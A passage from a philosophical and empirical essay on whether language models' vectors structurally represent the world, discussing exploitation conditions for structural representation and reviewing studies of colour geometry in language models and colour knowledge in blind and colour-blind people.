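A structure may not represent the most natural relation it matches. Suppose a librarian counts how often the names of each pair of Polish cities appear on the same page and enters the counts in a table. The table matches the counts exactly and the distances between the cities roughly. If distance is the more natural relation, choosing by naturalness would make the table a poor record of distances, when it is plainly a good record of how often the names appear together.

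Requiring relations to be causally active is a partial improvement. Williams borrows an example from Shea in which the neurons in someone's brain differ slightly in hue, and the hues happen to mirror some relation in the environment. Nothing in the brain responds to the hues, so they represent nothing. This requirement rules out inactive relations inside the system, but it doesn't settle what the active ones represent, since a frog's brain might well respond to the distances that match the asteroids.

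We could also require that the target helped to cause the arrangement of the internal states. This rules out the asteroids, but not the location of Warsaw, people's beliefs about it or the texts they wrote, because all three are links in the causal chain that produced the vector. Choosing the nearest link would make every vector about text, and by the same rule people would see only patterns of light, never mugs. Choosing the most remote link would go past Warsaw's location to its causes, such as a convenient place to cross the Vistula.

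Søgaard now defends a more modest position than the five steps suggest. He claims empirical support only for what he calls weak referential semantics, a link between words and some representation of the world rather than the world itself. He also thinks that structure naturally fixes the reference of colour words, but that the reference of proper names is more naturally fixed by chains of speakers who pass a name on. "Warsaw" is a proper name, so on this view a map-like arrangement of vectors probably does not connect it to the city.

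## What it takes to exploit a correspondence

Newman's argument implies that some correspondence can be found almost anywhere, so structural theorists have looked for a further condition for content. Most of them require that the correspondence be used in some way. A map of Poland in a closed drawer matches the country as well as one that a driver is following, but only the driver's map helps to explain how the driver got to Kraków.

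Facchin points out in *Maps, simulations, spaces and dynamics* that some theories use exploitation to explain why a state represents anything at all, while others use it to explain why the state represents one thing rather than another. Williams raises both questions about language models.

### What the theories add to resemblance

In 1996 Robert Cummins distinguished a representation's content from its target. On his account, the content is whatever structure the representation matches, and the target is what the system ought to be representing on that occasion. Error is possible because the two can differ. Someone who uses a street plan of Warsaw in Kraków, for example, has an accurate plan but is applying it to the wrong city. The match doesn't determine the target, which depends on the function of the process that uses the representation.

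Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie added interpretation in 2004. A paper map needs a reader, but a brain has no inner reader for its states, so they take interpretation to be the effect a state has on how the system behaves towards the thing represented. Facchin notes that the correspondence they have in mind holds between a network's whole range of activation patterns and the domain that the network sorts into categories. City vectors should also be compared with the map as a set, because the vector for "Warsaw" alone isn't laid out like anything on the map.

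William Ramsey asked in 2007 what job a state has to do to count as a representation. *Representations gone mental* (Morgan 2013) illustrates the challenge with a physiologist who claims that kidneys use representations to filter blood. Once we know about the nephrons and the hormones, representations seem to explain nothing more. Ramsey answers that some states do their job by standing in for something else, as a model does. One of his examples is a toy car with an S-shaped groove inside. As the car rolls forward, a rudder follows the groove and turns the wheels, and the car gets round an S-shaped road because the groove has the same shape as the road.

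Ramsey is less helpful on what determines a representation's target. He suggests that it depends on the behaviour researchers are trying to explain. On his view, if they posit an inner map to explain how a rat gets home, the map is about the rat's surroundings and not some configuration of stars. Morgan objects that a rat's map would then not be about anything definite until someone studied the rat. The problem would be worse for language models, because a geographer and a linguist could give different accounts of what the same vectors represent and both be right.

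In 2017, Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski tried to make the role of similarity testable. They held that similarity is causally relevant to a system's success when changing how well its representation matches the target would change how well the system does. Gładziejewski had earlier listed three further features that inner maps should share with paper ones: they guide action, they can work without current causal contact with the terrain, and their user can detect errors in them.

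Shea calls an outcome a task function when a system produces it reliably because evolution or learning has favoured it. In his theory, a structure represents a target when the correspondence between them helps to explain how the system achieves such an outcome. A language model's task is hard to identify, so the theory is easiest to follow in a rat, whose task is fairly clear.

### Place cells and the hue of neurons

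John O'Keefe and Jonathan Dostrovsky found in 1971 that certain cells in a rat's hippocampus fire mainly when the rat is in a particular place. Shea, in *Organized Representations Forming a Computationally Useful Processing Structure*, and Artiga describe how such place cells could serve as a map:

1. While the rat moves around, the cells that fire track where it is.
2. Cells for nearby places tend to activate one another, so co-activation among cells mirrors nearness among places.
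3. Before a run, the cells for places along the route fire in the order in which the rat is going to pass through them.
4. If the rat can run through several such chains and take the shortest, it will take the shortest route.

Suppose the left passage to some food corresponds to a chain of four cells and the right passage to a chain of seven. The rat goes left. If a researcher rewired the cells so that the left chain had ten cells, the rat would go right and walk further than it needed to. On Shea's account, one cell's activation of another itself represents that the places corresponding to the two cells are near each other.

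The correspondence does not depend on where place cells sit in the brain. Maley writes that nearby place cells represent nearby locations, but Artiga cites recordings that found at most small clusters of cells arranged this way. *Organization and Structure in the Service of Systematicity* (2021) agrees with Artiga and adds that even a perfect layout would not be enough for Shea, who requires co-activation to vary with distance and direction.

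Step 4 is partly conjecture. Researchers have recorded the sequences, but Artiga, following Shea, only supposes that rats choose by comparing the lengths of these sequences. Shea mentions many other proposals, including some in which the whole array of cells works in parallel. So structural theorists' favourite example shows what exploitation would look like, but it is less certain that rats choose routes this way.

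A system can exploit a correspondence only if its later processing responds to the internal relation in question, a condition called causal sensitivity. If slight differences in hue among a person's neurons happened to mirror some relation in the environment, dyeing the neurons at random would not change the person's behaviour. The hues therefore fail this condition, which the co-activations meet.

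In the first visual area of the brain, neighbouring cells respond to neighbouring points in the visual field, so the area contains something like a map. One explanation is that this layout saves energy, because cells that respond to neighbouring points need strong connections, and short connections use less energy. Artiga points out that if this is the only reason for the layout, moving the cells around without changing their connections would leave vision as good as it was. In that case, the brain would not be exploiting the correspondence between the layout and the visual field.

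Exploiting a correspondence requires success relevance as well as causal sensitivity, meaning that success at a task must depend on how well the internal relation matches a given target. Even if the frog's brain responded to the distances that match the asteroids, a better match would not help the frog catch flies. Artiga, drawing on Gładziejewski and Miłkowski and on Shea, gives a test for success relevance. If strengthening the correspondence makes success more likely, and weakening it makes success less likely, that is some evidence that the system exploits it.

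In Artiga's example, a child paints every flower in a garden pink, and the bees from a nearby nest learn to link pink with nectar. Bees near a sunflower field learn to link yellow with nectar. Both links match what the bees have experienced so far, but only the link with yellow matches a lasting connection. When the paint comes off, the garden bees do badly. The bees' success therefore depends on how well the link matches the lasting connection, not just past experience. Artiga doubts that bees also meet the condition of causal sensitivity, because probably no further component in the bee responds to how strong the link is. So a system can meet either condition without meeting the other.

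The test is harder to apply when two possible targets resemble each other. Anything that improves the match between a model's vectors and the map of Poland will usually also improve the vectors' match with what people write about Poland. Finding out which match matters requires changing one match while holding the other fixed.

### Reading one value and comparing two

"Exploiting a correspondence" is ambiguous, and Artiga thinks much of the dispute about structural representation comes from this ambiguity. Artiga's first definition, DEF1, requires the correspondence to explain how the system succeeds by using its individual states. DEF2 requires it to explain how the system succeeds by using those states together with the relations between them. DEF3 is stricter and adds causal sensitivity.

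Some crickets can hear the ultrasound of hunting bats, which helps them escape. Suppose a cell in the cricket's ear is either on or off, and fires 50 times as fast when it is on. Suppose also the bat's ultrasound has 20,000 times the frequency of ordinary background noise. Then "fires 50 times as fast as" corresponds to "has 20,000 times the frequency of", and there is a very small structural correspondence between the cell and the sounds. The cell meets DEF1, because this correspondence helps to explain the cricket's success in the loose sense that the cell comes on at the right moments as long as the correspondence holds.

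If the cricket were injected with a substance that made the cell fire 100 times as fast when on, without changing when it comes on, the cricket would escape as often as before. It uses the fact that "on" goes with ultrasound, but not the relation between on and off. The cell therefore fails DEF2. Artiga says much the same of light receptors that respond in degrees. One could explain how the system works by listing each firing rate, the light intensity that goes with it and the effect it has, without mentioning any relation between the rates.

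The same distinction applies to a language model. A model might encode latitude along one direction in its activations, with Warsaw at about 52 and Madrid at about 40. To say how far north Warsaw is, the model would read off Warsaw's value and turn it into words. To say whether Warsaw is north of Madrid, it could compare the two values, or it could recall a memorised answer for that pair of cities without using either value. Shifting the encoded values would show which it does.

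| Encoded values | Reads Warsaw's latitude | Compares the two latitudes | Memorised the pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warsaw 52, Madrid 40 | "52", right | "yes", right | "yes", right |
| Both raised by 10: Warsaw 62, Madrid 50 | "62", wrong | "yes", right | "yes", right |
| Only Madrid raised, by 15: Warsaw 52, Madrid 55 | "52", right | "no", wrong | "yes", right |

Raising both values equally leaves the difference between the cities unchanged, so only the model that reads a single value makes a mistake. Raising Madrid's value alone reverses their order, so the model that compares the values gets the order wrong, while the model that reads Warsaw's value still gets Warsaw's latitude right. Reading a latitude therefore relies on what each state corresponds to, as the cricket does, while comparing latitudes relies on a relation between states. A linear probe would score equally well on all three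 models. Only such interventions can tell them apart, and researchers have carried out some on real models.

### Do detectors qualify too?

Several philosophers have argued that structural theorists cannot draw the distinction they usually want between maps and detectors, such as thermostats and smoke alarms, which merely respond to something. Morgan observes that many detectors respond in degrees. Fruit flies have neurons whose activity rises and falls with the temperature, so the relations between levels of activity mirror the relations between temperatures, and the fly uses this to avoid heat. Morgan thinks that detectors with only two states also have a structure, though a simpler one. An oil light measures something just as a fuel gauge does, but with fewer distinctions.

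Morgan also argues the converse, that structural representations are detectors. Morgan considers the psychologist Randy Gallistel's version of the structural theory the strongest, and it requires the outside system to causally influence the internal one. A daily body clock meets this requirement because daylight keeps it in step with the Earth's rotation. The Somalian cavefish has evolved without sunlight for millions of years, and its 47-hour clock no longer tracks anything outside, so the clock represents nothing. But plants have working body clocks too, so Morgan concludes that structural representation is not distinctively mental.

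Nirshberg and Shapiro make the point with a spring scale, in an argument Maley recounts. A scale that moves smoothly with weight is a structural representation if anything is. It remains one if we swap in a spring that moves in one-gram steps, then two-gram steps, and so on. Eventually we have a scale that moves only once, at 100 kilograms, which makes it a detector.

In *Structural representations do not meet the job description challenge* (2021), Facchin drew a more radical conclusion. He argued that some detectors have all the features on Gładziejewski's demanding list, but he did not think detectors are representations. The position of a gun's firing pin indicates whether someone has pulled the trigger, and gunmakers put the pin there for that reason, but the pin only passes on a cause and represents nothing. If structural representations work in the same way, they aren't representations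 either.

Artiga replies that these critics have DEF1 in mind. Simple detectors meet it, but many, including the cricket's cell, fail DEF2. Maley answers the argument from the spring scale with two sensors that stop the conveyor belt at a supermarket checkout. One measures the distance to the nearest item and stops the belt when that distance is short enough. It has only two outputs, but we could give it any number because it responds to a magnitude. The other stops the belt when an item breaks a beam of light. It tracks only whether an item is present, which does not come in degrees, so it is not a coarse version of anything more fine-grained.

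Facchin has since withdrawn part of the objection. In the later paper he distinguishes structural maps, where the parts of one object mirror the parts of another, from structural spaces, where a range of possible states mirrors a range of conditions. No single thermometer reading has parts that mirror the temperature, so a thermometer is not a structural map, and he now says he was wrong to treat detectors as structural maps. Detectors with graded responses do have structural spaces.

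The geometry of a language model's city vectors looks more like a structural space than like a map. The map-like pattern appears when someone compares the vectors for many cities, just as the order of temperatures appears when someone compares many thermometer readings. The vector for "Warsaw" is not itself a small map of Poland. A good fit to the map therefore does not show that the model is doing anything more map-like than a thermometer does.

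Artiga also worries that the more conditions a definition adds to resemblance, such as causal sensitivity or use in planning, the more it looks as if those conditions make a state a representation and resemblance contributes little. This is a problem for anyone who thinks that structure makes something a representation, but less so for someone who wants to know what the city vectors are about, since they would still have to ask which correspondence explains the model's success.

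### Organised families of states

Shea's 2023 paper describes a middle ground between arbitrary signals and maps. Paul Revere's famous lantern code was arbitrary. One lantern meant that the British army was coming by land and two meant by sea, but nothing about the numbers one and two suited them to those meanings. If the brightness of the lantern had instead shown the size of the army, similar signals would have had similar meanings, and Shea would call the family of signals organised.

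The more waggles a honeybee makes in its dance, the further away the nectar is. Differences between dances therefore correspond to differences in distance, but bees respond to one dance at a time, and nothing in a bee depends on how one dance compares with another. So the dance is not a structural representation on Shea's definition. Shea makes the same point in a reply to critics, saying that a systematic range of states is useful but that this alone does not make the relation between two states carry content.

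Organisation has benefits of its own. One mechanism can handle every distance in the bee dance, whereas vervet monkeys need a separate call for eagles, snakes and leopards. An organised system also extends to new cases. Even if no bee had ever danced about nectar 400 metres away, the right number of waggles would still fall between those for shorter and longer distances. A latitude direction in a language model would extend to new cases in the same way, and a probe's success on held-out cities may show no more than this.

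It is not obvious which side of Shea's line a comparison of two latitudes falls on. Shea considers a neuron that adds the firing rates of two others, each of which represents a number of objects. The sum depends on both rates, but Shea denies that any relation between the two neurons represents anything. A model that compares the latitudes of Warsaw and Madrid also computes with two separate values, but the result depends only on how the two states relate. Raising both inputs by ten would change their sum but leave the comparison unchanged. Artiga accepts a similar case, in which some animals find their way back to food by comparing what they see with a stored snapshot, and the difference between the two represents the distance left to go.

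Not everyone accepts Shea's line. *Predication as Structural Representation; Concepts as Information Compression-Decompression Hubs* cites Gallistel's definition, which requires a matching relation among the internal states but does not require that relation itself to carry content. The post suggests that Gallistel's usage is probably closer to the dominant one in the sciences of the mind.

Maley holds that structural representation and analog representation are the same thing. An analog representation uses one magnitude to represent another, as a thermometer uses the height of a column to represent temperature. A map does this in two dimensions. A grid of thermometers across a region, all read at once, gives the kind of temperature map that weather forecasters use. Between the single thermometer and this map, Maley sees no point at which a different type of representation begins. On this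 view, a model that represented latitude and longitude along two directions would have a structural representation even if nothing in it ever compared two cities.

Maley is only classifying things that we already take to be representations. The temperature of the Nikola Tesla statue in his office probably rises and falls with that of the air, but he doesn't think the statue represents the air. He says that to find out whether something in a brain or a language model is a representation, we have to look at what changes it and what it changes. Mallory denies that analog representation is the same as structural representation. He thinks an analog format is useful in itself, because a small error in the state produces only a small error in the content, but that structural representation begins when computations act on the relations between states. For city vectors, the dispute is partly about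 terminology, since Maley and Mallory would both want to know what the rest of the model does with them.

### Attention and relations between vectors

Mallory argues that language models have a component suited to acting on such relations. The layers of a modern language model contain attention heads, which control how much information each token takes from earlier ones. A head computes a score for a pair of tokens with activation vectors h_i and h_j:

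score(i, j) = (W_Q h_i) · (W_K h_j)

W_Q and W_K are tables of weights that the model learned in training, and the dot multiplies the two resulting lists entry by entry and adds up the products. The higher the score, the more the later token takes from the earlier one, so the model's next steps depend on how the two vectors relate. Mallory contrasts this with older recurrent networks, which compress all earlier input into one running vector and have no built-in operation for comparing two words. This contrast seems slightly overstated, because a recurrent network could learn to keep two latitudes in different parts of that vector and subtract one from the other. Still, attention makes comparison a basic operation that the model applies to every pair of tokens it processes together.

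This shows that some relations between vectors affect what language models compute, but not that distance on the map is one of them. Because W_Q and W_K transform the vectors differently, the attention score can be high for two vectors that are far apart and low for two that are close together. A head's score might depend on the grammar of "Warsaw" and "Madrid" and not on their latitudes.

Researchers typically measure feature geometry by giving a model one place name at a time and comparing the vectors afterwards. The vectors for "Warsaw" and "Madrid" then come from separate runs, so nothing in the model can respond to the distance between them. The model may still benefit from how its vectors are organised, because similar vectors tend to lead to similar continuations. But it can use the distance itself only if both cities appear in the same passage and some component responds to the difference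 between their vectors.

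## Colour: physical surfaces, human perception and colour words

It is easier to test whether a model's vectors follow physical facts, human perception or language with colours than with places. A surveyor, a resident and a newspaper reporter will usually agree about where Warsaw is, but a physicist comparing the wavelengths of two lights, an ordinary person looking at them and a linguist asking whether they share a name can give three different answers about how similar the lights are.

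### Wavelength, appearance and names

A surface's reflectance is the proportion of light that it sends back at each wavelength. The light that reaches the eye can therefore differ in a great many ways, but daytime vision reduces it to three numbers, because the eye has three types of cone cell. Each type adds up the light according to its own sensitivity:

response = Σ E(λ) s(λ)

where E(λ) is the amount of light at wavelength λ and s(λ) is how sensitive the cone is to it. Two lights with the same three sums look the same, however different they are physically. Suppose that yellow light produces a response of 0.9 per unit in the long-wave cones and 0.5 in the middle-wave cones, green light 0.8 and 1.0, and red light 0.25 and 0. (These numbers are invented, and the short-wave cones hardly respond to any of the three.) Half a unit of green plus two units of red then gives 0.9 and 0.5, exactly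 like one unit of yellow. Such pairs are called metamers, and screens depend on them, since a yellow patch on a screen contains little or no yellow light.

Whether two lights look the same depends on the viewer. Lillo, Davies and colleagues explain that someone who lacks one type of cone can match any colour by adjusting just two lights. That person will therefore confuse some lights that most people can tell apart.

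Hues also form a circle, whereas visible wavelengths lie on a line from about 400 nanometres (violet) to about 700 (red). Green lies between violet and red on this line, but violet looks more like red than green does. The purples complete the circle by filling the gap between violet and red. They are mixtures of light from both ends of the line and have no single wavelength.

Colour words add a third structure to those of physical surfaces and human perception. Twomey, Roberts and colleagues (2021) note in *What we talk about when we talk about colors* that languages divide colours into remarkably consistent categories, partly because people share mechanisms of perception, but that the boundaries are not identical. Russian, for example, has separate everyday words for light blue (*goluboj*) and darker blue (*sinij*).

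| Pair | Physical difference | Appearance to most people | Names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow light and a matching mixture of red and green | large | the same | "yellow" for both |
| Violet light and red light | near the maximum for visible wavelengths | somewhat alike | different |
| Light blue paint and dark blue paint | mostly in how much light they reflect | clearly different | both "blue" in English, different in Russian |

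Most studies of colour in language models use CIELAB, a colour space that the International Commission on Illumination published in 1976. Its coordinates are lightness, position between green and red, and position between blue and yellow. The calculation starts from the responses of an average observer, so metamers, which have different spectra but look the same, get the same coordinates. It then adjusts the space so that equal distances correspond roughly to equally visible differences. CIELAB therefore models how colours look to people with typical vision, and matching it does not show that a language model's features also match the physical properties of surfaces.

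### Colour words in text-trained models

The first full test was *Can Language Models Encode Perceptual Structure Without Grounding?* (Abdou, Kulmizev and colleagues, 2021). It used three text-trained models, BERT, RoBERTa and ELECTRA, and an existing survey in which 51 people had named 330 standard colour samples. Abdou and colleagues gave each colour word, such as "violet", the average CIELAB position of the samples that people had called by that name. To get a vector for each word, they put it into three simple sentence frames, such as "the … is violet", with 18 different objects, and averaged the model's activations.

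They then compared the distances among the 18 most common colour words with the distances in CIELAB, using similarity analysis with Kendall's τ. This rank correlation is based on how often two pairs of colours fall in the same order of similarity in both sets of distances. BERT's best layer scored 0.24 and ELECTRA's 0.23. A score of 0.24 means that the order matched in about 62 per cent of comparisons, against 50 per cent by chance. The correlations were statistically significant, and disappeared when they shuffled the colours.

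That match is real but modest, and much simpler methods came close to it. fastText, a static word embedding, scored 0.23, and a table of co-occurrence statistics for words up to three places apart scored 0.17. BERT's ability to process a whole sentence therefore added almost nothing to the match. Smaller versions of BERT scored 0.08, 0.11, 0.10 and 0.16, from smallest to largest, which supports Abdou and colleagues' conclusion that larger models match better, though the score did not rise with every increase in size.

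The linear probes look far more impressive. They predicted the CIELAB coordinates of samples with a selectivity of 0.76 for BERT and 0.78 for ELECTRA, on a scale where 1 would mean explaining all the variance with none explained on shuffled labels. Abdou and colleagues conclude that the probes must be reading information in the word vectors, not memorising. But the design leaves a shortcut open. The probes needed one vector per colour sample, and the researchers built it by averaging the vectors of the words that people had used for that sample:

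v_sample = Σ p(word | sample) · v_word

If 30 people out of 50 called a sample "blue" and 20 called it "turquoise", its vector was 0.6 times the "blue" vector plus 0.4 times the "turquoise" vector. A linear probe W turns this into 0.6 W v_blue + 0.4 W v_turquoise. As long as the 18 word vectors are linearly independent, W can send each of them to any point in CIELAB. The probe can therefore learn a point for each word and place a new sample between those points, weighted by the proportion of people who chose each word. Random word vectors should work nearly as well. Shuffling coordinates among the samples doesn't test for this, because it also destroys the link between the names and the colours. Giving each word a random vector would have been a better control.

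This would explain why every method did about equally well, with the co-occurrence tables scoring between 0.70 and 0.72 and the smallest BERT 0.73. Much of the probes' success probably comes from the naming survey. Naming data are rich enough for this. *Color Space of Normally Sighted and Color-Deficient Observers Reconstructed from Color Naming* describes how researchers estimated the differences between coloured lights purely from which of five names people applied to them. The similarity analysis avoids this problem by comparing the word vectors directly, so its modest score of 0.24 is the better guide to what BERT learned.

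Abdou and colleagues also asked why some colour words fit CIELAB better than others. Words that often occur in fixed phrases, such as "Red Army" and "Black Death", fitted less well. Words that often modify a noun directly fitted better, but frequent use in statements like "the banana is yellow" made no difference. So a colour word's vector tends to match the colour's appearance less closely when people use the word for something other than describing how things look. This is what one would expect if the vectors reflect how people use the words, and that use depends on appearance only some of the time.

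Everyday descriptions of colour are less orderly than 18 common words. In *Perceptual Structure in the Absence of Grounding for LLMs*, Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo (2023) used more than 950,000 colours named by visitors to a website, including "dead field green" and "funeral roses". The match between the vectors and the colours was low overall, and it fell further as the descriptions became more subjective. It held mostly within narrow groups of descriptions. Among yellows, the score was 0.81 for descriptions involving the sun and 0.74 for those involving bananas, but 0.45 when the researchers combined both groups with descriptions involving taxis.

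The same study included a test in which two colours appear in one passage, so that a model could in principle use the relation between them. After some completed examples, the model had to fill the gap in sentences of the form "[one description] is … than [another]", and the researchers ranked its guesses among 81 comparatives, such as "darker" and "deeper". The models did surprisingly well, often ranking the right word first, and did almost as well when the descriptions were subjective. Loyola and colleagues suggest that the models keep some structure that they can't translate into colour coordinates. That may be right, but the wording sometimes reveals the answer, as in their example that "light forest greenish" is lighter than "dead field green", where the first description already contains the word "light".

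### The result in 2026

*Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) repeated the comparison layer by layer on newer models, including Llama 3.1, Mistral and Gemma 2. It used centred kernel alignment, which compares two tables of similarities and gives 1 for a perfect match. On samples of 122 English descriptions, the text-trained models' scores peaked between 0.20 and 0.26 and fell to between 0.08 and 0.17 by the last layer. Scores reached 0.31 to 0.41 for descriptions that contained a basic colour word, such as "bright red", but stayed at or below 0.10 for those without one, such as "dull teal".

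According to the abstract, the peak is in intermediate layers. In three of the five text-trained models, however, the peak in the samples of 122 was at layer 0, where each token still has its fixed starting vector and the model has done no processing. This agrees with fastText's strong results five years earlier. The models' grasp of perceived colour similarity seems to come largely from word associations, and further processing mostly adapts the vectors to other purposes.

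The paper also compared descriptions of the same colours in different languages. The geometries for different languages agreed with each other (around 0.6 to 0.7 in layer 0 for most models) much better than with CIELAB. The paper infers that models learn a universal geometry of colour language, not of colour perception. But some of this agreement may come from shared words (the Portuguese data include "navy"), and we would also expect languages to agree if their speakers have the same kind of eyes. As with maps of cities, a low overall score doesn't show that a model lacks information about colour.

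Probes did recover some of that information. In Mistral's sixth layer, a probe distinguished warm colours from cool ones with 96.7 per cent accuracy, although it could have done much of this by learning which colour words are warm. Loyola and colleagues say that the match with CIELAB predicts such accuracy, and for one model on one dataset the two correlated at 0.70 across layers. But only 12.5 per cent of their 120 correlations were significant, and about 5 per cent would be by chance, so this is weak evidence that the geometry matters for the task. Changing the colour features inside a model tests this more directly.

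Words can also identify a shade only so precisely. Cheng and Cotterell tested their theorem on nearly 39,000 rounds of a game in which a speaker describes one of three colour samples and a listener picks it out. "Darkish red" may be enough when the other two samples are green, but the same words may fit quite different reds in another round. They calculated that, for a given tolerance in CIELAB, no method could recover the intended colour from the words alone more than 70 per cent of the time. None of six models reached that ceiling, including three trained on images. A colour word covers a region that varies with the alternatives, so even perfect vectors for colour words would map the regions and not every shade inside them.

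### Asking GPT models how similar colours are

Researchers could not download the weights of GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, so they asked these models for similarity judgements instead of measuring vectors. *Large language models predict human sensory judgments across six modalities* (Marjieh, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) used 14 colours that people had already rated for similarity, each a single wavelength between 434 and 674 nanometres. The researchers gave all three models the colours as hex codes, the six-character codes used on web pages, along with three human ratings as examples. GPT-4's ratings correlated with people's at 0.89. When the researchers added interpolated colours and arranged all 23 by GPT-4's ratings, the colours formed a wheel, although the original 14 lay along a line of wavelengths.

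There are two reasons to doubt that the model recovered the circle from text alone. The first is that GPT-4 was trained on images as well as text, though Marjieh and colleagues doubt that the images mattered much, since GPT-4's advantage over its predecessors was no larger for colour than for musical pitch. The second, more serious reason is that the prompt used hex codes. A hex code gives the amounts of red, green and blue light that a screen should emit, and whoever converts a wavelength into one has to choose amounts that look right to a human eye. The code for violet includes some red, for example, so the prompt already contained part of the circle.

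Kawakita, Zeleznikow-Johnston and colleagues (2024), in *Gromov–Wasserstein unsupervised alignment reveals structural correspondences between the color similarity structures*, checked whether simple arithmetic on the codes could explain the result. They used 93 colours and ratings from 426 people with typical colour vision. The correlation with people's ratings was 0.77 for GPT-4's ratings, 0.71 for distances in CIELAB, 0.62 for GPT-3.5's ratings and 0.60 for distances in screen values. By this measure, GPT-4 was only slightly closer to people than CIELAB distance, a standard formula for colour differences.

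They then removed the labels. Given only two tables of dissimilarities, D for people and D′ for the model, a program looked for the pairing Γ of colours that makes

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

as small as possible. Γ_ik is how strongly the program pairs the people's colour i with the model's colour k. A good pairing is one in which the dissimilarity of any two colours for people is close to the dissimilarity of their partners for the model. Søgaard's radio would have to solve the same problem to match its colour words to its camera. For GPT-4 the program matched 91.4 per cent of the colours correctly, for GPT-3.5 11.8 per cent, and for CIELAB 4.3 per cent, against about 1 per cent by chance.

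So GPT-4 did not merely compute CIELAB distances, but the contrast may overstate how much better it captures perception. GPT-4 and the human participants both answered on a scale from 0 to 7 with similar instructions, and people tend to rate all sufficiently different colours as very different, whereas CIELAB distances keep growing. A rank correlation ignores this difference, but the formula above compares the sizes of the dissimilarities, so CIELAB could fit the human ratings less well simply because its distances level off less. The GPT-3.5 result is probably more relevant to models that have seen only text, and it shows only a coarse match, since the program tended to pair neighbouring colours rather than identical ones.

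Kawakita and colleagues also had ratings from 257 people with red-green colour blindness. These participants' judgements of the colours they saw correlated with GPT-4's at 0.67, but the program matched only 1 of the 93 colours. GPT-4's judgements thus fit most people's colour perception much better than that of people with red-green colour blindness.

*Large Language Models Estimate Fine‐Grained Human Color–Concept Associations* (Mukherjee, Mohapatra and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-4's ratings of how strongly 71 colours go with various concepts correlated strongly with people's ratings. *Beyond Color Geometry* (2026) argues that geometry, similarity judgements and categories capture different aspects of colour perception, and that earlier measures leave out how far a shade belongs to a category and how categories overlap. A model could do well on one of these aspects and badly on another,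 much as current text-trained models give good probe results although their overall geometry fits CIELAB poorly.

### What a match with CIELAB is a match with

If a future text-trained model had colour-word vectors that closely matched CIELAB, what the match showed about the world would depend on what colours are.

Physicalists hold that colours are physical properties of surfaces, so a tomato is red whether or not anyone is looking at it. The property they usually propose is reflectance, and since surfaces with different reflectances can look the same, many physicalists identify a colour with a set of reflectances. The word "red" can then refer to something entirely physical. But the similarities among colours are harder to find in the physics. If we compared surfaces by how much their reflectances differ at each wavelength, some pairs that are close together in CIELAB would be far apart.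 None of the studies of language models described here made that comparison. Their evidence concerns the similarities that people see among surfaces, so a physicalist who wants the vectors to represent relations among the surfaces themselves needs more than this evidence.

Two surfaces also differ physically in how they affect the three types of human cone under a given light, and one could state the size of that difference without mentioning anybody's experience. But here too, the structure that fits best isn't the most natural one, because only someone interested in human vision would single out this relation from the countless other physical relations between surfaces. A bird with a fourth type of cone would group the same surfaces differently.

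Other philosophers tie colours to human responses. On a view that goes back to John Locke, a tomato's redness is its disposition to look red to normal viewers in normal light. Two surfaces are then similar in colour exactly to the extent that they look similar to such viewers, so CIELAB approximates the structure of the colours themselves. That structure is also distal, since it concerns tomatoes and lemons and not the words for them. Similarly, a mushroom is poisonous because of what it does to a human body, but a list of poisonous mushrooms is still about mushrooms.

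If this view is right, colour vectors can be about both the world and human perception, at least where perception means how things look to people and not what they believe about how things look. The view raises the question of whose perception counts. Either people with typical vision set the standard for everyone, or there is one set of colours for them and another for colour-blind people, and GPT-4's judgements fit the set for people with typical vision.

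On either view, the use of words remains a third candidate. Abdou and colleagues could place "violet" in CIELAB only by asking people what they call violet, so their target already combined perception with naming. Separating the two requires colours that look the same to two groups of speakers but get different names. Marjieh and colleagues came close to this when they asked GPT-4 to name the same 330 hex codes in English and in Russian. In Russian it divided the blues into *sinij* and *goluboj*, as Russian speakers do, but drew the line elsewhere, with *sinij* the main choice for 18 samples, compared with 29 for people. Its naming therefore depended on the language as well as the colour. It would be more useful here to know whether its similarity judgements also change with the language. If it judged two blues less alike when prompted in Russian, that would be evidence against the view that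 its judgements track only perceived similarity. The evidence would not be decisive, because Russian speakers may really see the two blues as less alike. Marjieh and colleagues take their results to support the idea that language can reshape perception.

### Colour knowledge without colour vision

People blind since infancy also have to learn about colour largely from talk. In 1978 Gloria Marmor asked blind and sighted people to compare 36 pairs of colour words, and used their answers to arrange the words into wheels. The American Scholar reports that people blind since infancy tended to swap neighbouring colours, such as gold and yellow or purple and violet, and varied more from person to person than sighted people did.

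Marmor used a similar procedure to one that Roger Shepard and Lynn Cooper had already used to test second-order isomorphism on colours, which they reported in full only years later in *Representation of Colors in the Blind, Color-Blind, and Normally Sighted* (1992). They had people rank all pairs of nine hues by similarity, sometimes from the names alone and sometimes from the colours themselves. The rankings from people with normal vision formed the same colour circle both times. Colour-blind people's rankings also formed the full circle when they worked from the names, but when they looked at the colours, the circle collapsed along the line between red and green.

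A colour-blind person can therefore have two structures for the same hues, one from their own vision and one for the colour names. The second fits other people's vision better than it fits their own. When such a person ranks "red" and "green" as very different, we would normally say that they are right about the colours, even though they cannot see the difference, and not just about how people use the two words. So a structure learned from talk can still be about colours. Extending this conclusion to a language model would need a separate argument, because the model has never handled a coloured object or asked anyone to pass one.

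Colour-blind people still see some colours. The totally blind participants did less well. All of their results fell outside the range of people with normal colour vision, although they partly overlapped with those of the colour-blind. One participant was a rod monochromat, who sees shapes and shades of grey but no hues. This person's ranking roughly resembled those of people with normal colour vision. Shepard and Cooper conclude that experience, language and innate structure may all contribute. If innate structure does contribute, that is an important difference from a language model, whose vectors start out random.

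Later results for blind people are more favourable, but they don't all agree. Saysani's thesis, *How the Blind “See” Colour* (2017), describes the earlier findings as inconsistent and reports that people born blind and people who lost their sight later both arranged colour terms in an approximate colour circle. It also reports that printing the names on coloured cards restored much of the missing red-green dimension in colour-blind people's judgements. The colours on the cards hadn't changed, so the words must have changed how people compared them.

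Blind people's knowledge of colour also goes beyond which colours are alike. Neuroscience News' *Blind People Can't See Color but Understand It the Same Way* describes research at Johns Hopkins University in which people born blind understood, as sighted people do, that two bananas are likely to be the same colour and why. Many blind people also associate red with heat and blue with cold, as sighted people do. Van Paridon, Liu and Lupyan looked for a source of these associations in the statistics of language (*How do blind people know that blue is cold?*), and Liu, van Paridon and Lupyan showed that static word embeddings contain them (*Learning about color from language*, 2025). This makes it plausible that blind people learn the associations from what others say, but it doesn't show that they do.

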